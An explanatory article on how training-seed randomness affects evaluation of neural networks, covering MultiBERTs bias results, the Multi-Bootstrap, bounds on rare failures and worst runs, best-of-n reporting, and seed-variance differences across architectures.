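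Measurements of bias in one BERT checkpoint did not generalize to the training procedure. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 classifiers on each of five checkpoints. One checkpoint differed from the other four, with an average gender correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for one of the others. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) used five of the new pretraining runs. Tang and Jiang had each model fill the gap in sentences such as "___ is a doctor" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". Across 923 professions, these ratios correlated at only about 0.6 between pretraining runs. A list of the professions that BERT associates with men would therefore differ substantially from run to run. Tang and Jiang caution that such ratios do not directly predict bias in a finished application.

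Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining each of the 25 checkpoints for 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". This reduced the bias in most checkpoints, lowering the average gender correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, with almost no change in accuracy.

### Dividing runs between the two stages

Suppose that a developer pretrains P times and fine-tunes each checkpoint F times. The average of all PF scores contains the average of P checkpoint effects and the average of PF fine-tuning effects. Its variance is

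σ²_P/P + σ²_F/(PF)

Increasing F shrinks only the second term. If pretraining accounts for 30 percent of the variance, averaging 100 fine-tunings of one checkpoint is as precise as averaging 3.3 fully independent runs. Twenty fine-tunings of each of five checkpoints match the precision of 15 independent runs, and four fine-tunings of each of 25 checkpoints match that of 53.

Analyzing all the runs as independent hides this loss. Zhong and colleagues first treated 50 models of each size as independent and estimated that their smallest BERT was better than the largest on at least 6 percent of test examples. The estimate fell to 4 percent when they combined the five models from each checkpoint, which left ten independent results for each size.

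Pretraining costs more than fine-tuning, so the best design depends on price as well. Let one pretraining run cost c_P and one fine-tuning run c_F. A budget C pays for P = C/(c_P + F·c_F) checkpoints. Substituting this into the variance gives

(σ²_P + σ²_F/F)(c_P + F·c_F)/C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two terms that depend on F, namely F·σ²_P·c_F, which rises with F, and σ²_F·c_P/F, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

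F = √((c_P/c_F) × (σ²_F/σ²_P))

The budget does not appear in this formula. A larger budget should pay for more checkpoints, each with the same number of fine-tunings.

A MultiBERTs pretraining run takes 1,728 chip-hours, and each pronoun classifier takes 4. Suppose every chip-hour costs the same and the fine-tuning variance is three times the pretraining variance, which is roughly what D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun results imply. The best number of fine-tunings per checkpoint is then F = √((1,728 / 4) × 3) = 36. Ten checkpoints with 36 fine-tunings each would take 18,720 chip-hours. The table compares other designs that fit within that budget.

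| Checkpoints | Fine-tunings of each | Standard error of the mean, as a multiple of σ_P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,248 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 36 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.63 |

Any F from 12 to 108 keeps the variance within about 10 percent of the minimum, so a rough guess at the variance ratio is enough to choose F. Few developers can afford to pretrain one of today's largest models twice, and no number of fine-tuning runs can substitute for a second checkpoint.

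When someone else has already pretrained the checkpoints, c_P is zero and the formula gives an F of zero. In practice, this means fine-tuning every available checkpoint once before fine-tuning any of them twice. With 25 fine-tunings, using each MultiBERTs checkpoint once would give a standard error of 0.40σ_P, compared with 0.57σ_P for fine-tuning five checkpoints five times each and 1.06σ_P for fine-tuning one checkpoint 25 times.

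### The Multi-Bootstrap

A claim about a training procedure has to allow for both the limited number of checkpoints and the limited number of test examples. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap resamples the two together:

1. Make a table with a row for each test example and a column for each pretraining seed, and enter whether that model got that example right. If there are several fine-tunings per checkpoint, average over them.
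2. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and allowing repeats. Draw rows in the same way.
3. Compute the score of each drawn column on the drawn rows, and average these scores.
4. Repeat the draw 1,000 times or more.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages as the confidence interval.

To compare two methods, the researcher computes the difference between their averages in every draw. If both methods start from the same checkpoints, as with the swapped pronouns, each draw must use the same columns and rows for both to keep the benefit of pairing. If the methods have separate checkpoints, they share only the rows in each draw. The p-value for an improvement is the share of draws in which the difference has the wrong sign.

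In the paired comparison of gender correlations, the reduction of 0.16 had a p-value of 0.001. Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the text with swapped pronouns, to see if this worked better than adding the text at the end. The correlation fell by a further 0.06, but the p-value was 0.13. Resampling only the seeds would have given a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the 60 occupations would have given 0.053. A researcher who ignored the small number of occupations would have reported a clear benefit from full pretraining.

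### Reliability with few seeds

The mathematical guarantee for the Multi-Bootstrap applies when the numbers of seeds and examples are both large. Test sets often have thousands of examples, but pretraining with even five seeds takes a lot of compute.

Resampling treats the checkpoints from the n observed seeds as the entire population, which shrinks the estimated variance between seeds by a factor of (n − 1)/n. The interval also extends only about 1.96 standard errors each way, less than Student's t-distribution requires for a few seeds. The table gives approximate results for normally distributed scores and a test set so large that only variation between seeds matters. The widths are multiples of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across checkpoints.

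| Seeds | Half-width, bootstrap | Half-width, t-distribution | How often a "95%" bootstrap interval contains the true mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.30 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 25 | 1.92 | 2.06 | 93% |

With three seeds, one draw in 27 (3.7 percent) picks the lowest seed three times. That is more than the 2.5 percent that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest.

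P-values have the same weakness. If a new method does better on all five paired seeds, it also does better in every resample of those seeds, however small the differences. Resampling the test examples adds some variation, but with a large test set the p-value will still be close to zero. Yet if the two methods were equally good, the new one would still do better on all five seeds one time in 32 by chance. Using five paired seeds, Sellam and colleagues report p < 0.001 for an MNLI improvement from 83.7 to 84.4 percent after longer pretraining. The improvement may well be real, but a test that used only the direction of the five differences could not give a p-value below 0.03.

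The method can also produce intervals that are too wide. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyzes the same scheme of resampling rows and columns and finds that it counts the variance specific to each row-column combination about three times. It cites a proof by McCullagh (2000) that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such tables. The overestimate matters most when models make largely independent errors, as on ordinary test data. With the variance components of the fully trained CIFAR-10 models, five runs have a true standard error of 0.19 points, and the bootstrap would give about 0.21. On shifted data, where real differences between checkpoints often dominate, the intervals from a few seeds will usually be too narrow. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) studies a version for more than two crossed factors.

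With fewer than about ten checkpoints, it is safer to average the scores of each checkpoint's fine-tuning runs and calculate a t-interval from those averages, or from their paired differences when comparing two methods. This interval treats the test set as fixed, so if the test set is small, as with 60 occupations, the researcher must account for that uncertainty separately.

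## 278 pretraining runs: rare outcomes and worst cases

If an outcome occurs in one pretraining run out of twenty, a set of 25 checkpoints has a 28 percent chance of missing it. Estimating how often such outcomes occur takes hundreds of runs, which is usually practical only with small models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park pretrained 278 small Transformers that differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the data order.

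The models learned about a synthetic world of 5,175 cities. Park (2026) built an earlier version from 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones in the Atlantic, described in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. The pretraining text consists of statements such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, which gives the distance between two cities identified only by codes. There are seven kinds of geometric statement. The models are never given the cities' coordinates, so they have to infer the cities' relative positions from the statements.

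Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The shifted test combined cities from both groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing would score 6 percent, and always giving the most common angle would score 10 percent. Models whose pretraining text never linked the two groups scored at most 20 percent, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 20.5 percent as generalization.

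| Tier | Accuracy on mixed groups | Runs | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super | 40% or more | 3 | 1.1% |
| Good | 30 to 40% | 12 | 4.3% |
| Boundary | 20.5 to 30% | 47 | 16.9% |
| Bad | 20.5% or less | 216 | 77.7% |

The final pretraining losses of all 278 models fell within a 5 percent band, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Each accuracy is the model's highest during fine-tuning, and a developer without shifted test data would not know when to stop to get it. Two models from the good tier ended fine-tuning at 25 to 27 percent, and one from the super tier ended no higher than 23 percent.

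### Choosing a run by its loss

Models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better on the mixed groups (r = −0.41), but loss was a poor guide to the best models. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the 15 good runs (those in the top two tiers), while 27 models picked at random would include 1.5 on average. With so few models, the true share of good runs at low loss could be anywhere from 1 to 24 percent, so choosing by loss may help somewhat, but here it would have missed the other 13 good runs.

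To remove differences in loss, Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each first reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 8 to 45 percent and correlated at 0.84 with the results from the finished models, so most of the ranking was in place before pretraining ended.

Ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning did not identify the good runs either. The median model scored 89 percent on new examples of the kind it had trained on, and models that failed on the mixed groups scored about as well on these examples as models that succeeded. A linear probe for the correct angle, applied to the pretrained model's activations before fine-tuning, was a better predictor. The 27 models with the best probe scores included 7 of the 15 good runs.

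### Pretraining seed and fine-tuning seed

The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9 percent of the variance when Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each. That share is too high for all 278 models, because Yang and Park chose the seven to cover all four tiers. The seven models' median scores ranged from 6 to 39 percent, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the seed's share was 73.6 percent, and the standard deviation between the models was only 3.6 points.

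The boundaries between the tiers are less reliable than the large differences between models. Across its 14 fine-tunings, the super model scored between 34 and 45 percent, with a median of 39, so it missed the 40 percent cutoff at least half the time. One of the boundary models had a median of 13 percent. Yang and Park assigned the tiers from one fine-tuning run per model, and a model that ranks near the top of 278 probably owes some of its score to luck in fine-tuning. But the super and good models never scored below 31 percent, and the two bad ones never scored above 10.

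The ten-by-ten crossing of initial weights and data orders started from ten seeds, three of them in the top two tiers. Of the 90 new combinations, 14 (16 percent) scored above 20.5 percent and two (2 percent) reached the good tier, compared with 22 and 5.4 percent of the 278 ordinary runs. Reusing parts of good seeds therefore worked no better than drawing new ones. Models with the best seed's initial weights and other data orders averaged 15 percent, and models with its data order and other initial weights averaged 18 percent.

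Yang and Park then trained two bad models to match the internal activations of a super model, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. This raised their accuracy on the mixed groups to about 28 percent, whereas training them to match the super model's outputs instead left it at about 7 percent. The difference suggests that the good runs had learned a more useful internal map of the cities.

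These results come from six-layer models of an artificial world, tested on one new task. Yang and Park also fine-tuned Pythia language models of two sizes, using ten public pretraining runs for each, to answer questions that combine two facts about invented people. On combined questions about people who had not appeared in such questions during fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent for the 160-million-parameter models and from 30 to 54 percent for the 410-million-parameter models. Real language models can therefore differ considerably between pretraining seeds even after the same fine-tuning, but ten runs cannot show whether a few in a hundred are exceptionally good. Nobody knows whether the proportions in the synthetic world apply to larger models.

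### The chance of missing a rare outcome

Suppose that an outcome occurs in a share p of all runs. A single run fails to show it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that none of n runs shows it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

In the synthetic world, 15 of 278 runs, or 5.4 percent, were in the top two tiers. A researcher with ten runs would have missed them all with probability 0.946¹⁰, or 57 percent, and would probably have concluded that the procedure cannot produce a good model. The number of runs that gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05, which gives

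n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.054, this is 54 runs. When p is small, n is approximately 3/p.

| Share of runs with the outcome | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Chance that 50 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | under 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5.4% | 85% | 57% | 6% | 54 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 61% | 299 |
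| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% | 2,995 |

The 5.4 percent rate is an estimate, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 9 percent, so a researcher repeating the study might need about 30 to 100 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing a good one. The rate also depends on the cutoff. If a good run must score at least 40 percent, the rate falls to 1.1 percent and the number of runs needed rises to about 280.

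Seeing one good run also takes far fewer runs than measuring how common good runs are. A set of 54 runs would contain about three good ones on average. If it contained exactly three, the 95 percent interval for the true rate would be about 1 to 15 percent.

A few training runs can easily miss a rare failure. Choi and colleagues trained a detector of false statements repeatedly, and about one run in five failed. A developer who trained it three times would have had about a 50 percent chance of seeing no failures. If the failure rate were 1 percent, ten test runs would show no failures about 90 percent of the time, but a service that used the same configuration to train a separate model for each of 1,000 customers would produce about ten failed models.

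Missing a rare success is usually less serious than missing a rare failure. A developer who finds one good model can keep and copy it, so the procedure only has to succeed once. But anyone who retrains regularly will eventually encounter failures, and needs some limit on how bad and how frequent they are.

### A lower bound from the worst run

A developer may want to know the 5 percent quantile, the score that only one run in twenty falls below. The worst observed score can provide a bound on it, whatever the shape of the distribution. Each run has a 95 percent chance of scoring above the 5 percent quantile, so all n runs score above it with probability 0.95ⁿ. Otherwise, at least one run is at or below the quantile, and so is the worst run. The probability that the worst score is a valid lower bound is therefore

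1 − 0.95ⁿ

The probability that the worst of n runs scores below the 5 percent quantile is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first exceeds 95 percent at n = 59. After 59 runs, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of all future runs will score above the worst one so far. For the 1 percent quantile, the probability is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the developer needs 299 runs for the same confidence.

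Statisticians call such a bound a tolerance limit. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces the method to Wilks (1941), who based it on the ranking of the observations. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof by Robbins that only limits based on ranking can work for every distribution. It also notes that these limits require a wider interval or a larger sample than a developer would need if the distribution's shape were known.

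The argument works for any number of runs, but small samples bound only the less extreme quantiles. With 95 percent confidence, at most 63 percent of new runs would score below the worst of three, which is a very weak bound, and at most 26 percent would score below the worst of ten. Among McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, the lowest accuracy on the difficult lexical-overlap category was 5 percent, so a new run would have at most about a 3 percent chance of scoring lower, with 95 percent confidence. The same reasoning applies to the best run. In the synthetic world, at most about 1.1 percent of new runs would beat the best of the 278, likewise with 95 percent confidence.

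The range of results from 100 runs covers 98 percent of the distribution on average, but *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* calculates that a researcher can be 95 percent confident only that it covers at least 95.3 percent.

The worst of 59 runs is also usually well below the 5 percent quantile, which makes it a poor estimate of that quantile. Half the time, fewer than 1.2 percent of all runs would score lower than the worst of 59. The bound can also change considerably when the experiment is repeated. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated samples of 59 runs each, using the largest value as an upper limit. In theory, the limit should hold in about 952 of the samples, but the limits varied, and each new sample had an even chance of giving a larger limit than the one before. The paper treats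 this variation as a weakness of the method. The guarantee is still correct, but it only covers how often the bound holds, not how close two developers' bounds will be.

With more runs, the developer can use the second-worst or third-worst score as the bound, which varies less from one set of runs to another. For the 5 percent quantile at 95 percent confidence, the second-worst score requires 93 runs and the third-worst requires 124. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) describes the same tradeoff between sample size and the variability of the bound for contamination measurements. A developer with 80 runs still has to use the worst score, which gives 98 percent confidence but a bound that is lower than 95 percent confidence requires.

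All these bounds apply to test scores. Large test-set noise widens the spread of those scores, so the bound will usually be lower than the bad models' true accuracy would justify.

### No failures so far

Often the developer has already chosen an acceptable level, and every run has reached it. The failure rate could still be above zero. A 95 percent upper bound is the highest rate p at which a sample with no failures would still have a 5 percent chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

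p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is approximately 3/n. After 10 runs without a failure, the bound is 26 percent, after 30 it is 10 percent, and after 300 it is 1 percent. Three successful runs, a common number in published work, allow a failure rate of up to 63 percent.

This formula requires independent runs. Yang and Park apply it to models whose pretraining text kept the two groups of cities apart until a later stage linked them. None of 25 fine-tuning runs generalized to mixed groups, and they report that the true rate is below 11 percent. But the 25 runs came from five pretrained models, each fine-tuned five times, so they are far from independent. Counting each pretrained model once gives no successes out of five and an upper bound of 45 percent. Yang and Park may well be right that such models rarely generalize, but the comparison between the two groups of models supports this better than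 the 11 percent bound does.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, a developer needs 59 runs with no failures. Bounding the 5 percent quantile takes the same number of runs because the calculation is the same, with "below the quantile" in place of "below the acceptable level". The test is strict, since a configuration that fails in only 1 percent of runs will have at least one failure among 59 nearly half the time. A test that allows one or two failures rejects fewer good configurations but takes more runs.

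| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 5% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 5% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 5% | 87% |

The developer must choose the row in advance. Someone who sees a failure in the first 59 runs and then extends the test to 93 has had two chances to pass, so the overall confidence is below 95 percent.

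### Bounds that assume a bell curve

If scores follow a bell curve, a developer can get a bound from far fewer runs by using the mean and standard deviation. The 5 percent quantile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. A few runs give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation, so the bound has to be lower, at k standard deviations below the mean, where k depends on the number of runs. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists a k of 7.655 for three runs and 4.202 for five, at 95 percent confidence.

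The invented configuration from the first section had a mean OOD accuracy of 66 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points over five runs. Its bound is 66 − 4.202 × 5, or 45 percent. The next table shows how the bound would change with the number of runs if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same.

| Runs | k | Lower bound on the 5% quantile, bell curve (%) | Quantile that the worst run bounds, any distribution |
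| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7.66 | 28 | 63% |
| 5 | 4.20 | 45 | 45% |
| 10 | 2.91 | 51 | 26% |
| 50 | 2.07 | 56 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.93 | 56 | 3.0% |

With unlimited runs, the bound would reach 57.8 percent, and ten runs come within about 6 points of that. Without the bell-curve assumption, ten runs cannot bound the 5 percent quantile at all. But the assumption has to hold in the lower tail, where ten runs provide almost no data, so statistical tests for a bell curve do not help much.

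The method fails when the scores have a second peak, and the error depends on whether the sample includes runs from that peak. Suppose that 80 percent of runs score close to 97 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the other 20 percent score below 70, roughly like the detector of false statements. A sample of five runs will include no low-scoring runs 33 percent of the time. The developer then calculates a bound of about 97 − 4.2 × 1, or 93 percent, and concludes that at least 95 percent of runs will score above it, when only about 80 percent will. The stated risk of such an error was 5 percent. With ten runs, the error still occurs 11 percent of the time, or 35 percent if only 10 percent of runs score below 70.

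If the sample does include failures, the standard deviation is so large that the bound is useless. The two-peaked scores of Sahu and Pandey's website agent had a mean of about 52 percent and a standard deviation of about 35 points. For ten runs, the bound would be 52 − 2.91 × 35, or about −50 percent, which rules nothing out because a success rate can't be negative.

Ruling out a second peak takes about as many runs as the bound from the worst run, because the chance that n runs all miss a peak with probability p is again (1 − p)ⁿ. The bell-curve bound therefore saves runs only when the developer already has good reason to expect a single peak, perhaps from many earlier runs of a similar configuration.

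### Ten seeds and adversarial perturbations

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao found that results differed widely between models trained with ten different seeds, but they used a different sense of worst case, the worst change to a single image. Their proofs rule out adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen deliberately to make the model give a wrong answer. The images came from the same source as the training data, so the models were not tested on a new kind of data.

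The standard deviation of 28.8 points (28.9 in the paper's tables) and the gap of 83 points come from classifiers of handwritten digits. On average, 54.3 percent of 100 images had a proof when each pixel could change by up to 0.007. The models' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each model when it reached 99.4 percent accuracy on the test set.

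The spread also depends on the size of the permitted change. The average share of images with a proof fell from 81.6 percent at 0.006 to 22.3 percent at 0.008, about 30 points for each increase of 0.001. Two models one standard deviation apart therefore differ by about as much as a single model would if the limit rose from 0.007 to 0.008. The models differ greatly in how many images have a proof at one particular limit, but much less in how large a change they can typically withstand. The program had only five minutes for each image, so a missing proof does not mean that a harmful change exists.

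Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points and the second-largest was 8.5. For photographs of Mars, the standard deviation across seeds reached 11.8 points, which Le and Cao report is significantly larger than 8.5 (p = 0.046). But they chose the size of permitted change with the most variation out of the six they tested, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests. The result for digits is much clearer, but Le and Cao trained their models in the ordinary way, while many of the 11 papers propose special methods for making proofs easier. Those methods may change how much seeds matter.

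Ten seeds were enough to show that the digit models differed greatly, but too few to show how badly a rare model might perform. The worst result among the ten gives a bound only on the 26 percent quantile. Assuming a bell curve gives a bound of 54.3 − 2.91 × 28.9, or about −30 percent, which is too low to be informative. Without that assumption, bounding the 5 percent quantile would take 59 seeds. Checking 100 images on each of the 59 models, at one perturbation size and up to five minutes per image, would take at most 492 hours, or about three weeks on a single machine.

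## Ten thousand seeds: the best run and the distribution

A researcher who trains a model many times can publish the best result and leave out the rest. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much this could change a result on ordinary test data. (The command in the title sets the seed in PyTorch.) He trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each, and with 500 seeds for a minute each. On ImageNet, he used 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks, so the seed affected only the new last layer and the fine-tuning.

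| Experiment | Runs | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Gap (points) | Gap expected from a bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 | 1.82 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
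| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer pretrained without labels | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The last column shows that the extreme seeds are about as extreme as a bell curve predicts, although Picard calls them "black swans". The best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is usually almost four standard deviations above the mean.

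Picard's further conclusion, that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, doesn't follow from the spread staying the same after accuracy leveled off. Independent errors on each image would also produce a stable spread. The binomial formula gives 0.30 points of noise for 10,000 test images, which is more than the whole observed spread. Jordan's lucky seeds also lost almost all their advantage on new images.

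A lucky score can still mislead readers. Picard thinks a half-point gain on ImageNet is enough to help a paper get into a selective conference. He also argues that researchers may search for lucky seeds unintentionally, because every small change to a model gives them another random draw. Major computer vision conferences receive over 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers tend to favor high scores. Picard's CIFAR-10 models were only about as accurate as the best ones of 2016. He expects better training to reduce the variation but not remove it.

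### How the best score rises with more runs

Let F(v) be the probability that one run scores v or less. The best of n independent runs scores v or less only if all of them do, so the probability of that is F(v)ⁿ. This probability falls as n grows, so the best score tends to rise even though the method has not improved. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for 5 runs, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

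| Runs | Expected best, CIFAR-10, short training (%) | Expected best, BERT on lexical overlap (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0 | 28 |
| 5 | 90.3 | 42 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 46 |
| 100 | 90.6 | 58 |

The BERT column uses McCoy and colleagues' results on cases where the shortcut fails, and the best of their 100 runs actually scored 55 percent. The increase from reporting the best run is proportional to the spread across runs, so it distorts results much more on shifted data than on in-distribution data.

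Suppose two methods have the same distribution of OOD accuracy, with a mean of 66 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher trains the older method 5 times and the newer one 100 times while trying out small changes that turn out to have no effect. If accuracy is normally distributed, the best older model scores 66 + 1.16 × 5 = 71.8 percent on average and the best newer one scores 66 + 2.51 × 5 = 78.5 percent, a gap of 6.7 points. All 105 runs are equally likely to be the best, so the best run comes from the newer method with probability 100/105, or 95 percent. This probability does not depend on accuracy being normally distributed.

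Even when both methods get the same number of runs, comparing their best runs favors the more variable method. Over ten runs, a method with a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 5 has an expected best of 73.7. A method with a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected best of only 71.1, although its typical run is better.

### Expected best score for a given budget

*Show Your Work* (2019) proposes a way to report best scores along with the effort behind them. A researcher who has trained N models estimates how good the best of n would be on average, for every n up to N, and plots the results as a curve. The calculation replaces F(v) with the share of observed scores at or below v. Without ties, the k-th lowest score is then the best of n with probability

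(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The expected best is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability of being the best. The invented configuration from the first section had OOD accuracies of 59, 65, 66, 67 and 73 percent. With n = 2, these scores have probabilities of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best of two runs is 68.4 percent. With n = 1, it is the mean, 66 percent.

This estimate is slightly too low because the formula allows the same run to be drawn twice. Averaging the higher score over all ten pairs of different runs gives 69.0. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimator is biased, reported that it gives poor bootstrap intervals, and derived an unbiased one. However, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's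 Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An unbiased estimator can lead to more wrong conclusions if its estimates vary more from one set of runs to the next.

The method was designed mainly for hyperparameter searches, where the preferred model can depend on the budget, meaning the number of settings tried. *Show Your Work* compared logistic regression with a neural network on classifying film reviews, using 50 random hyperparameter settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score for budgets of fewer than 10 settings, and the network did for larger budgets. The researchers also estimated that matching the published score of a question-answering model would take about 55 settings and 18 days on one graphics processor. The model's original paper had not reported its tuning budget.

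The calculation requires independent draws, such as different seeds or randomly chosen settings, so it does not apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose the next setting. It also cannot predict the best score from more than N runs.

### When a best-of-n score is legitimate

Reporting the best of n runs is reasonable if three conditions hold. Choosing among n models must be part of the method, so that anyone who uses it will also train n models and keep one. The developer must choose the model using different data from the data used to compute the reported score. The paper must also state n and the total compute, because a method that needs 20 runs takes 20 times as much compute to train as one that needs a single run.

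*Show Your Work* praises a follow-up to BERT that came close to this standard. The follow-up's researchers took the best of 20 or 100 random initializations to match BERT's published results, and also reported the distribution of validation scores.

Under these conditions, the final score is a fair estimate for the selected model. But the 20 runs produce only one observation of the method. Measuring how much its selected models vary requires repeating the whole selection, so five observations would take 100 runs.

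### Choosing a run for shifted data

Selecting by ID score helps on shifted data only as far as the two scores are correlated across runs. If they follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, and the shifted scores have standard deviation σ, the model with the best ID score out of n is expected to beat the average on shifted data by

r × (expected best of n, in standard deviations) × σ

For D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models on ObjectNet, r was 0.22 and σ was 0.2 points, so selecting the best of 50 by ID accuracy would gain about 0.1 points (0.22 × 2.25 × 0.2). On pixelated photographs, where σ was 2.4 points, the correlation could have been zero. Even with a correlation of 0.28, selecting by ID accuracy would gain only 1.5 points, compared with 5.4 points for selecting on the pixelated photographs themselves.

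A developer who picks the best run by its score on the shifted test set can no longer use that set for an unbiased evaluation, because part of the best run's lead over the mean is test-set noise. If the total standard deviation is 5 points and the noise standard deviation is 1 point, the best of ten runs scores about 7.7 points above the mean, and noise accounts for 1/25 of that, or 0.3 points. With only 100 test examples, noise could account for about half of the lead.

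The rest of the advantage is real but may apply only to that type of shift, as it usually did for Jordan's models. The selected run's score therefore doesn't estimate performance on a shift the developer has never seen. A developer who has data from the intended setting, such as a new hospital, can use part of it for selection and keep the rest for the final test. The same problem arises when choosing hyperparameters, as in the DomainBed benchmark.

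### How distributions differ between architectures

In *Measuring deep learning performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 runs. They trained image classifiers and models that forecast time series, such as electricity transformer temperatures. They kept the hyperparameters and data fixed within each experiment and did not test shifted data.

The table shows four forecasting architectures on one temperature dataset, each trained for the number of epochs that gave its lowest average error. Every range covers 100 runs, so the ranges are comparable.

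| Architecture | Epochs | Mean error | Range over 100 seeds | Range as a share of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoformer | 1 | 0.459 | 0.088 | 19% |
| iTransformer | 4 | 0.405 | 0.004 | 1% |
| TSMixer | 40 | 0.392 | 0.004 | 1% |
| NLinear | 9 | 0.392 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

Enough runs for NLinear would therefore be far too few for Autoformer. The difference between architectures also depends on training time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 10 epochs had a range of 11.0 points for a 20-layer ResNet and 3.3 points for a small vision transformer. After 200 epochs, the ranges were 1.2 and 1.3 points. The spread depends on the dataset too. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) used 50 runs for each combination of architecture and dataset. One architecture had both the smallest standard deviation, 0.13 points on CIFAR-10, and the largest, 0.69 points on a reduced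 version of ImageNet.

Coakley and Gundersen tested 122 distributions and found that 71 differed significantly from a bell curve. The difference was large in 39 cases, 37 of them in forecasting. The distributions for image classifiers were mostly close to a bell curve, which fits Picard's results.

Forecasting models also had more unusually bad runs, averaging 2.8 per 100 compared with 1.0 for image classifiers. Coakley and Gundersen take this as a sign of serious risk in high-stakes uses, but a user also needs to know how bad those runs are. The two researchers count a run as an outlier if its score falls outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. When nearly all runs score about the same, a tiny difference can make a run an outlier. NLinear had the most bad outliers of any architecture, yet in the table above its worst and best runs differ by only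 0.3 percent of the average error.

### What to report

A paper should give the score of every run, in a data file if there are too many for a table, so that readers can calculate any statistic they need and other researchers can reuse the runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 1,000 CIFAR-10 models that differ only in their seeds, and the published predictions of the MultiBERTs models, in a case study.

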